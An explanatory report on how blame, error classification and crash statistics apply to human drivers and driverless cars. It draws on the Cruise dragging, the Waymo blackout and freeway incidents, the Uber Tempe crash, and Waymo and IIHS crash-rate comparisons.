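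The rule would also explain why participants judged a human more harshly than a machine for plagiarising song lyrics. People usually see plagiarism as deliberate, so they would blame a human for bad intentions as well as for the bad result.

Stojilović's experiment supports a weaker version of the rule, in which intentions affect blame for both humans and machines, but more for humans. Evidence that the crash was intentional raised blame by 12 points for the human driver and 6 for the self-driving car. Evidence that the driver or car had tried to prevent the crash reduced blame for both.

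The evidence for the other half of the rule is weaker. Zhang and colleagues varied whether the illegal manoeuvre ended in a collision or a near miss, which depended on another road user and not on the driver's choice. Average blame was 5.5 out of 10 after a collision and 2.9 after a near miss, and the study did not detect a larger effect of outcome for the machine than for the human. People evidently judge human drivers' decisions by how they turn out too, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

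Outcomes can even affect how people judge the human more than how they judge the machine. *Intelligence brings responsibility* describes an experiment in which a person drove with the help of an AI assistant. Participants considered the two about equally responsible when the pair avoided a crash, but held the human more responsible when they crashed. Hidalgo's rule doesn't predict this, because it was designed for humans and machines that act separately.

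### Judges

Judges also seem to treat driverless cars more harshly than human drivers, even though they are supposed to set aside reactions that have nothing to do with the law. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reports two experiments with 967 American trial judges, one on fault and one on damages.

Kropka describes an experiment in which 531 judges considered a pedestrian's injury claim. Half were told that a human driver blinded by sunlight had hit her, and the other half that a self-driving taxi with a human supervisor had. The judges blamed the taxi's supervisor more than the ordinary driver, and they were more likely to let the pedestrian recover damages when a self-driving taxi had hit her.

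This experiment alone doesn't establish Rachlinski and Wistrich's conclusion that judges are biased against self-driving vehicles. The vehicle had a human supervisor, and a judge could reasonably expect more vigilance from someone whose only job is to watch the road. Some of the harsher judgement may also have fallen on the supervisor as a person in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

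The experiment on damages is more convincing. Judges awarded more compensation for the same injury, against the same defendant, when the only difference was that the vehicle drove itself. Compensatory damages are meant to make up for the victim's loss, and a broken leg costs the same to treat whether a person or a machine caused it. A judge might think being hit by a machine is more distressing, but otherwise the higher award is hard to defend.

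### The responsibility gap

A person normally deserves blame for harm only if they had some control over what happened and could have foreseen it. Nobody inside a driverless taxi controls it, and its engineers may not be able to predict what its learned models will do on a particular street. Some philosophers conclude that a machine can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame, and they call this a responsibility gap.

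The gap is different from the problem of many hands, in which several people contributed to the harm and it is hard to work out each person's share. If a rushed engineer, a careless tester and an ambitious manager each helped cause a crash, there are plenty of people to blame. Stojilović and colleagues discuss both problems and cite the philosopher John Danaher, who describes a "retribution gap" that arises when people want to punish someone for harm done by a robot but no one deserves punishment.

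Critics think the gap is smaller than it looks. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference paper on how people judge humans and robots that work together, gives the example of an AI system that wrongly ranks a hospital patient as low priority, and the patient dies as a result. It cites several recent responses suggesting that such cases may be less difficult than they first appear.

One reason to agree with the critics is that foreseeing a kind of harm can be enough to deserve blame for it. Cruise's engineers could not have predicted that a hit-and-run driver would throw a woman in front of one of their taxis, but they could have asked how a taxi would check that nobody was underneath it before moving after a collision. A company can also deserve blame for deciding carelessly where its cars drive, how much testing they get or when to withdraw them.

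A company can take every reasonable precaution and its car may still kill someone. Human drivers can also cause harm without being careless. If a healthy woman has her first seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist, she doesn't deserve blame, but her insurer can still compensate him. The law can also make a company pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless, so victims can be compensated even when no one is to blame.

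The public usually blames someone. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that people redirected blame to others when humans were less involved in the harm. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants put little blame on the users of fully autonomous cars and a lot on manufacturers and the government. These findings suggest that many people would reject the answer "nobody". They don't refute the philosophers, who are asking who deserves blame rather than whom people choose to blame.

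### How unclear responsibility feeds distrust

People may distrust a machine because they don't know who will be held responsible if it causes harm. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) analyses public comments on San Francisco's driverless taxis, and many of the comments concern accountability. One person wondered whom to exchange phone numbers with after a crash. Others complained that the police could not ticket the cars, and one pointed out that a drunk driver would at least face criminal charges.

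These complaints give people a reason for distrust that a low crash rate doesn't remove. The threat of a fine, a lawsuit or prison gives a driver or a company a reason to be careful even if they don't care about others. If people believe a company will face none of these after a crash, they have to rely on its goodwill. They also have more to lose, because an injured person may have to pay her own medical bills.

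Legal liability for driverless car crashes was slow to become clear. When Fortune (2020) asked who would be liable, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith replied, "It depends." He expected courts to decide case by case, as they had for human drivers. That may eventually produce sensible rules, but it leaves a cyclist today unsure who would pay if a driverless taxi hit her.

The comments can't show how common this worry is, because people who object to driverless taxis are more likely to write in. Some commenters may have distrusted the cars for other reasons and raised accountability because it was a respectable argument.

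Experimental evidence suggests that how officials assign liability can affect trust. Participants who learned that officials had placed too much liability for a crash on the human driver became less willing to buy an autonomous vehicle, and lower trust helped explain why. Placing too little on the driver had no detectable effect. Participants may have cared less about whether officials assigned liability correctly than about whether they could be blamed for the car's actions themselves.

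## Human errors and AI errors: how each is classified

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, looks for causes and does not assign blame. Knowing who is to blame for a crash doesn't explain how to prevent the next one. Classifying errors helps with this, since a driver who falls asleep and a driver who misreads a junction need different remedies. Psychologists have used a standard classification of human errors for decades. Engineers classify the errors of AI controllers differently, and each classification includes errors with no equivalent in the other.

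### Human errors

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed in 1983 that people control their actions at three levels. At the skill level they act automatically, as an experienced driver does when she keeps the car in its lane while talking. At the rule level they recognise a familiar situation and apply a learned rule, such as giving way at a roundabout. At the knowledge level no rule fits, so they have to reason from what they know, which is slow and often goes wrong. A driver who finds a loose horse on a motorway at night is working at this level.

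The British psychologist James Reason built on these levels in *Human Error* (1990). In his scheme, a slip is an action that goes wrong although the plan was right, as when a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a driver sets off at dusk and forgets to turn on the headlights. Slips and lapses happen mostly at the skill level.

In a mistake, the action goes as planned but the plan is bad. A driver makes a rule-based mistake when he sees an approaching car's indicator flashing, assumes the car will turn, and pulls out in front of it. He makes a knowledge-based mistake when he meets a flooded road for the first time, judges the water shallow, and drives in.

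A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as driving at 45 mph in a 30 mph zone to make up time. Reason and his colleagues asked 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations, and found that the two formed separate groups. Violations became less common with age, while errors did not. The remedies differ too. Clearer signs may help a driver who misunderstands a junction, but they won't help one who knows the speed limit and ignores it.

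Drunk driving involves more than one of these classes. Deciding to drive drunk is a violation, and alcohol then makes slips, lapses and mistakes more likely.

### AI errors

An AI controller's errors can arise at any step of the control loop. In the earlier example of a cyclist about to swing out around a parked van, a driverless car makes a sensing error if it misses her, loses track of her or mistakes her for part of the van. Sensing here includes interpreting the sensor data, which engineers often call perception. If the car sees her but expects her to stop behind the van, it makes a prediction error. If it predicts her path correctly but overtakes with too little room, it makes a decision error. If it chooses to brake but the brakes respond late, the error is in acting.

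Errors can be classified by their cause as well as by where they arose. One common cause is an input unlike the examples from which the software learned. A model trained on images of thousands of pedestrians may not recognise one in an inflatable costume, and it may give a wrong answer with high confidence. Another cause is a wrong specification, in which the software does what its designers asked but they asked for the wrong thing. For example, if they penalise sudden braking to keep passengers comfortable, the car may brake too gently when a child runs into the road.

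A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a short circuit in the steering. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns hazards that remain when everything works as designed, such as a camera that cannot see into a low sun. It also covers foreseeable misuse, including a driver who stops watching a system that needs supervision.

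The table pairs human errors with the AI errors that most resemble them.

| Human error | Closest AI error | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Slip, such as pressing the wrong pedal | Acting error, such as brakes that respond late | The machine's error usually has a physical cause, not a moment's inattention |
| Lapse, such as forgetting a cyclist seen a moment ago | Sensing error in which the software loses track of an object | Software can lose an object that is still in view of its cameras |
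| Rule-based mistake, such as trusting a misleading indicator | Prediction or decision error, often from a wrong specification | Every car with the same software has the same bad rule |
| Knowledge-based mistake, such as misjudging floodwater | Error on an unfamiliar input | A person is more likely to notice that the situation is strange |
| Violation, such as speeding to save time | None, although a car can break the law | Any decision to bend a rule belongs to the developer |
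| Impairment by alcohol, tiredness or anger | None | Sensors can get dirty or fail, but software doesn't drink |
| Many drivers skidding on the same icy morning | Common-cause failure | Human drivers respond to the same conditions in more varied ways |

Some of these human and AI errors are similar. For example, both people and driverless cars drive into floodwater. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because a software problem had led some of them into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

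### Common-cause failure

The most important AI error without a close human counterpart is common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many machines fail in the same way, often at the same time. A thousand driverless taxis that share software can all misread the same new road sign, whereas a sign that confuses one human taxi driver will probably not confuse the other 999.

Identical software is only one reason many self-driving cars might fail at once. They may also share a faulty map, a badly made sensor or a remote support team that can answer a limited number of calls. A bad update could make a whole fleet drive worse overnight, which has no real equivalent among human drivers.

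Common-cause failure can also defeat backups. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, carried two guidance computers so that one could take over if the other failed. Both ran the same software, which could not handle a number larger than its designers had expected. They failed within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket was lost. The second computer would have helped if a loose wire had disabled the first, but not with an error in the software they shared.

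Human errors cluster too, because fog, black ice and New Year's Eve drinking each affect many drivers at once. But some people slow down, stay at home or stay sober, so human drivers are less likely than a fleet of self-driving cars to all make exactly the same error.

### The Cruise crash

Real crashes seldom fit into one class. In October 2023, a Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman whom another driver had already hit. The crash involved errors at several steps of the loop. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data for an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a Californian regulator. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from that report in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). The details here come from these two analyses.

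The woman stepped into the road against a pedestrian signal while the taxi and a Nissan in the next lane were pulling away from the lights. As she crossed the taxi's lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She got out of the taxi's way, but oncoming traffic then blocked her and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

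The taxi's software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that could meet, but it checked only whether either of them would get in the taxi's way, not whether the Nissan would hit the woman. This was a prediction error, probably caused by an incomplete specification rather than poor sensors.

The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the taxi's lane. By then the taxi had made a sensing error: it had lost consistent track of her, although she was only a few feet away. She landed about 21.5 feet in front of the taxi, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The taxi sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

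Koopman concludes that the taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, whereas Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable. A car at that speed needs roughly 14 feet to stop when braking hard, so the taxi would have had to start braking within about 0.3 seconds. A computer can react that fast but a person can't, since Exponent allows drivers up to 1.5 seconds to react even to an obvious hazard. A human driver could have avoided her only by braking earlier, on seeing the Nissan hit her.

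The dragging had different causes. The software misjudged where the woman was and recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. Its rules were to stay in place after a frontal impact and to pull over after a side impact. It followed the wrong rule correctly, so this is the closest thing in the crash to a rule-based mistake. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its map, and the taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

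One of the taxi's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The taxi stopped after 20 feet because her body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's ability to move. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that a rule requiring the car to wait for the staff after hitting a pedestrian would have prevented the dragging.

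Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. In the terms of ISO 21448, the intended functionality was unsafe. The design is still open to criticism, because Exponent also concluded that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and stopped to investigate.

The human errors were of other kinds. The Nissan driver may have hit the woman through inattention, but driving away was a violation. The taxi may also have broken the law, since Koopman points out that California requires drivers to slow down for people in a crosswalk. But the taxi had no motive for breaking it, so its acceleration was a decision error rather than a violation. Whoever let the model's confidence override the crosswalk rule was responsible for that specification.

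Cruise's staff then made errors of their own. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff did not mention it aloud in meetings that day with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. They tried to play a video that showed it, but internet problems interfered. Journalists saw only a version that ended before the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash.

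Whether this was a mistake or a violation depends on what the staff intended. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, described poor leadership and bad judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company agreed to pay $500,000 in a deal that deferred prosecution.

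The concealment probably harmed Cruise more than the crash did. California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut 24% of its workforce. In December, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money the robotaxis would need.

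### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. The cars are programmed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

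At about 5 pm, requests began arriving much faster than usual and replies slowed down. A small excess of requests can cause long delays. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo warned that the total included stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals.

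The stops still had consequences for other people. In its own filing, San Francisco described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, as well as long waits for emergency dispatchers. At a city hearing in March 2026, a supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*).

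This happened because hundreds of cars relied on the same team at the same time, which is a common-cause failure. No single car had to make an obvious error. Asking for help at a dark junction is cautious, and a person who saw one car do it would probably approve. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

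The incident also involved an outdated specification. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo has since given the cars information about regional outages and set up alerts for surges in requests. Human drivers also caused congestion that evening, but they didn't have to wait for a remote team before moving.

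### Closed freeways

In 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway sections that road crews had closed. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six such events in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

Waymo gave two reasons why its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Sometimes the software failed to recognise the zone, which is a sensing error. Sometimes it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car could detect the cones and still drive between them. This is a decision error caused by a wrong specification.

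A passenger could often tell that something was wrong. Elliot Slade was in a Waymo that entered a construction zone in May. He recalled seeing signs, lights and police in the distance as the car sped up, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some human drivers also enter closed lanes, especially when drunk or distracted, but a sober driver among roadworkers would be unlikely to speed up.

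Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The recall report estimates that 100% of them had the defect, as one would expect when they all run the same software. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every car had an update meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them.

The update didn't solve the problem. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and that an officer had to swerve in front of a car that tried to pass the highway patrol on Interstate 280 the next day. The recall had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have helped the car respond to the patrol.

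When the DMV imposed its freeway ban on 11 November, it called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in other states, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

Waymo pointed out that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, and called the episodes largely isolated. The lack of injuries matters, but "isolated" is hard to accept because groups of cars made similar errors on the same day in April, May and November, which suggests a shared weakness rather than bad luck. The events also show a limit of fixing a whole fleet at once, since an incomplete correction leaves the remaining fault in every car.

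### When a human and a machine share control

Classifying errors as human or AI works best when the human or the AI does all the driving. Under partial automation, either can fail to make up for the other's error.

Supervisors' attention tends to fade, because they can usually look away for a minute without anything happening. Researchers call this automation complacency, and it gets worse as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a related problem in which designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the human to take over in the hardest moments, with less practice than before.

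Even an attentive supervisor needs time to look up, understand the scene, choose a response and carry it out. If the software hands over control a second before a collision, the supervisor is formally in control but can do almost nothing to prevent the crash.

All of these problems appeared in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software and a human operator in the driver's seat. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian.

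| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
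| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The wrong labels were sensing errors, but a design choice made them much worse. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it kept treating her as a new object and failed to detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

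The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it not to brake for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. It did not alert the operator when that second began. When the second ended, the software calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. It was designed not to brake hard just to reduce the impact, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

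The software limited braking to 0.71 g (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity). By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, steady braking at that limit, starting almost as soon as the software recognised the emergency, would have reduced the impact speed to about 20 mph. To achieve this, Uber would have had to relax the software's separate limit on how quickly braking could build up.

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, which might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to Volvo's simulations. Uber had switched the system off during automated driving because its radar could interfere with Uber's.

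The operator was streaming a video on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, and she did so 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid her or at least hit her more slowly.

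The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's unsafe crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. In Reason's terms, watching a video while supervising the car was a violation. But the NTSB also described the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber should have planned for.

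Recording the Uber crash as only a human error or only an AI error would be misleading. Uber limited the software's braking in emergencies because a human operator was there to brake, but the operator relied on the software and looked away while it was driving. Counting the crash as human error would make the software look safer than it was, and counting it as AI error would hide how much a watchful operator could have done.

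The same problem affects crashes that a supervisor prevents by taking over just in time. The software's error may then be missing from the statistics, so a good record under supervision doesn't establish how well the software would drive alone.

Uber later changed the software to keep the record of an object's movements when its label changed, to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and to brake even when braking could only make a crash less severe. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes would have been worthwhile even if the operator had been fully attentive.

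### The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes

Supporters of automation often say that human error causes 94% of crashes, and sometimes imply that driverless cars could prevent nearly all of them. Official bodies have made similar claims without giving a figure. The NTSB, for example, told the US Senate in testimony about the Tempe crash that human error could be linked directly to the "large majority" of road deaths.

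The figure comes from an NHTSA survey carried out between 2005 and 2007. Investigators examined 5,470 crashes, which they weighted to represent about 2.2 million across the country. For each crash they recorded one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events that led to it. They assigned this reason to a driver in about 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%. They couldn't determine the reason in the remaining 2%.

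Recording only one reason per crash leaves out the others. Suppose a driver crashes after taking a bend too fast on worn tyres, on a wet road where the warning sign has fallen down. The survey might record excessive speed as the critical reason, yet new tyres or a new sign could also have prevented the crash. NHTSA warns in its summary that the critical reason should not be read as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, the head of the NTSB, called the 94% figure misleading and urged the federal transport department to stop using it.

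Even if human error were the sole cause of 94% of crashes, replacing human drivers wouldn't remove 94% of crashes, because AI controllers make errors too. For example, if human error causes 94 of 100 crashes, and automation prevents 80 of those but causes 30 new ones, 50 crashes remain. That 50% reduction would still be a great improvement.

To prevent a crash caused by human error, automation also has to avoid making the same error. Driverless cars don't fall asleep, but they can misjudge a gap or go too fast for the conditions. In 2020 IIHS, the insurers' research group, examined more than 5,000 crashes from the same NHTSA survey. It estimated that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of them if their only advantages were seeing better and never being incapacitated. To prevent most of the rest, developers would have to program the cars to prioritize safety over speed and convenience.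 Waymo's low crash rate suggests that a company can prevent much more than a third, but that evidence comes from driving on real roads, not from the 94% figure.

The figure also doesn't measure how often humans avoid crashes. People brake for children, make room for bad drivers and recover from their own slips many times for every crash they have, but crash investigators never see those successes. Because humans do nearly all the driving, we should expect investigators to assign a high share of critical reasons to them. If AI controlled every car, investigators using the same method would assign nearly all critical reasons to AI, even if the cars crashed only once in a billion miles.

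## Comparing how often humans and machines crash

Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the L.A. Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But by Waymo's own figures, its cars drove about 5 million driverless miles there in 2024 and about 33 million in 2025, so reported crashes per million miles fell from about 14 to 7. Some of that fall may come from a change in federal rules in June 2025, after which companies no longer had to report the slightest bumps.

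A fair comparison of automated cars with human drivers needs crashes per mile and the same definition of "crash" for both. Early studies reached opposite conclusions. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes an analysis by Banerjee and colleagues of 42 Californian crashes from 2014 to 2016, which concluded that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. Around the same time, two researchers at IIHS found that Google's self-driving cars crashed 64% less often than human drivers. The studies covered different companies and counted different crashes. California made companies report crashes that caused any damage, while the IIHS researchers left out crashes too small for a police report.

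### The calculation

Waymo publishes a running comparison between its driverless cars and human drivers in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there with no human driver. The company produced the analysis itself and has an obvious interest in the result, but anyone can download the data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, applied the same basic method to the first 56.7 million miles.

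The first step is to choose which crashes to count. One of Waymo's main measures counts any crash in which someone reports an injury, however minor and whoever was at fault. Scrapes would be a poor measure because human drivers often don't report them, and deaths are still too rare for a clear comparison.

The next step is to count that outcome for both human drivers and driverless cars. Companies must report their driverless cars' crashes to NHTSA, while the figures for human drivers come from police records. The system depends on honest reporting, and Cruise accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record in 2023.

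Comparisons of human and machine crash rates should count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A collision between a Waymo and an ordinary car adds one vehicle to Waymo's total, so Waymo's rate should be compared with the 3.3. Using 1.9 would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

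Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes over the same 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had about 182, which is 82% fewer.

The last step is to estimate how much luck could have affected the result. Statisticians usually model counts of rare events with the Poisson distribution. If the expected number of events is λ, the chance of seeing exactly *k* events is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. Under this model, a count of 182 is consistent with a long-run average of about 157 to 210, at the 95% confidence level. Waymo's reduction would then be between 79% and 85%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from Waymo's count, because the human figures are based on billions of miles.

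An independent count of Waymo's crashes gives a similar rate. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a reporter used federal reports from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 to examine 78 crashes that had caused an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, which would put the rate below 0.78 such crashes per million miles, though the mileage figure still comes from the company.

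The range of 79% to 85% allows only for luck. A badly chosen benchmark could shift the result much further.

### Streets and neighbourhoods

Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them. The 82% figure therefore doesn't apply to freeways, where Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes in 2026. The benchmark covers only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, none of which gets much snow.

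Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so they average 3. A taxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5, because that is what human drivers would average if they drove in the same places. If the fleet has 2 crashes per million miles, its rate is 60% below the adjusted benchmark but only 33% below the unadjusted one.

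The adjustment is reasonable, but it makes the result depend on good estimates of how much people drive in each small area. San Francisco matters most because it accounts for 54% of the injury crashes that the benchmark predicts, but only 30% of Waymo's miles. The benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix and 2.49 in Los Angeles. If Waymo has overestimated how dangerous human driving is in San Francisco, the overall figure is too favourable to its cars.

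The time of day could matter too. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because the human mileage data come as annual averages. If its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the comparison is biased against Waymo.

### Crashes missing from the records

Many crashes by human drivers go unreported to the police. A driver who dents another car may settle in cash to keep her insurance premium down, or the other driver may have left the scene. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The share is much higher for crashes that only damage property, but Waymo's page gives two different figures for it, 60% and 69.7%.

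To correct for unreported crashes, Waymo assumes that about 147 human injury crashes happened for every 100 in the police records, so it divides the recorded number by 0.68. Without the correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes, instead of 82%.

The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off provide a useful check because Waymo does not adjust their numbers for unreported crashes. Its cars were in 0.29 such crashes per million miles, compared with 1.61 for human drivers, which is also 82% fewer.

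When a comparison includes minor crashes, ignoring underreporting by human drivers can reverse the result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes in the raw federal reports between June 2025 and April 2026, over an estimated 116 million miles. That rate, 5.6 per million miles, is higher than typical rates of police-reported crashes for human drivers. But the federal reports include many bumps that a person would never have reported to the police.

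Another solution is to record every contact for human drivers too, using sensors in ordinary cars. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a study of human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco that estimated one crash per 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. A rate of 5.6 per million miles looks very good by comparison. However, the paper criticises the study for being unclear about how it identified crashes inside the city and for switching to a higher crash rate partway through, so a company that chose this benchmark would make its cars look safer than the evidence supports.

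### The IIHS study

In July 2026 IIHS released *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which accounts for underreporting by removing minor crashes from the machine total instead of adding missing crashes to the human total. The researchers read the description of each crash that companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. They tried to ignore the company name on the car and the cost of damaged sensors, which can make a minor crash expensive.

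The comparison depends heavily on which crashes are judged worth reporting to the police. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the urban areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in those areas over about 50 million miles. The researchers judged that 25 of these were clearly worth reporting to the police and another 39 might have been. Counting both groups gives 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% fewer than human drivers. Counting only the 25 clear cases would have given 88% fewer, while counting all 372 would have given 7.4 per million miles, or 83% more.

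Including the doubtful cases was the cautious choice. The researchers also checked their classification against signs of police involvement in the federal reports. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had classed as clearly reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest, so the classes are sensible but imperfect.

| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
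| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | 50 million |
| Outcome | Any reported injury | Any crash a person would report to the police |
| Treatment of underreporting | Adds unreported human crashes | Removes Waymo's minor crashes |
| Human drivers | Weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives | Everyone in the urban area |
| Freeways | Excluded | Excluded |
| Result | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

Most of the gap between 82% and 68% probably comes from counting different kinds of crashes. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, Waymo had 81% fewer. An earlier Waymo study, which Jang cites, found the same pattern over 7.1 million miles, with 55% fewer police-reported crashes but 80% fewer injury crashes. The different periods seem to matter less. Waymo's figure was already 82% in December 2025, although most of the miles behind the two figures are the same.

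The close match between 81% and 82% is partly luck. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo at 0.28 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers at 1.49. Waymo's own figures are about two and a half times as high, at 0.67 for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo counts almost every claim of injury against its cars, even from people who complain of pain and then leave the scene, but it also uses a much higher human benchmark, so the percentages end up close.

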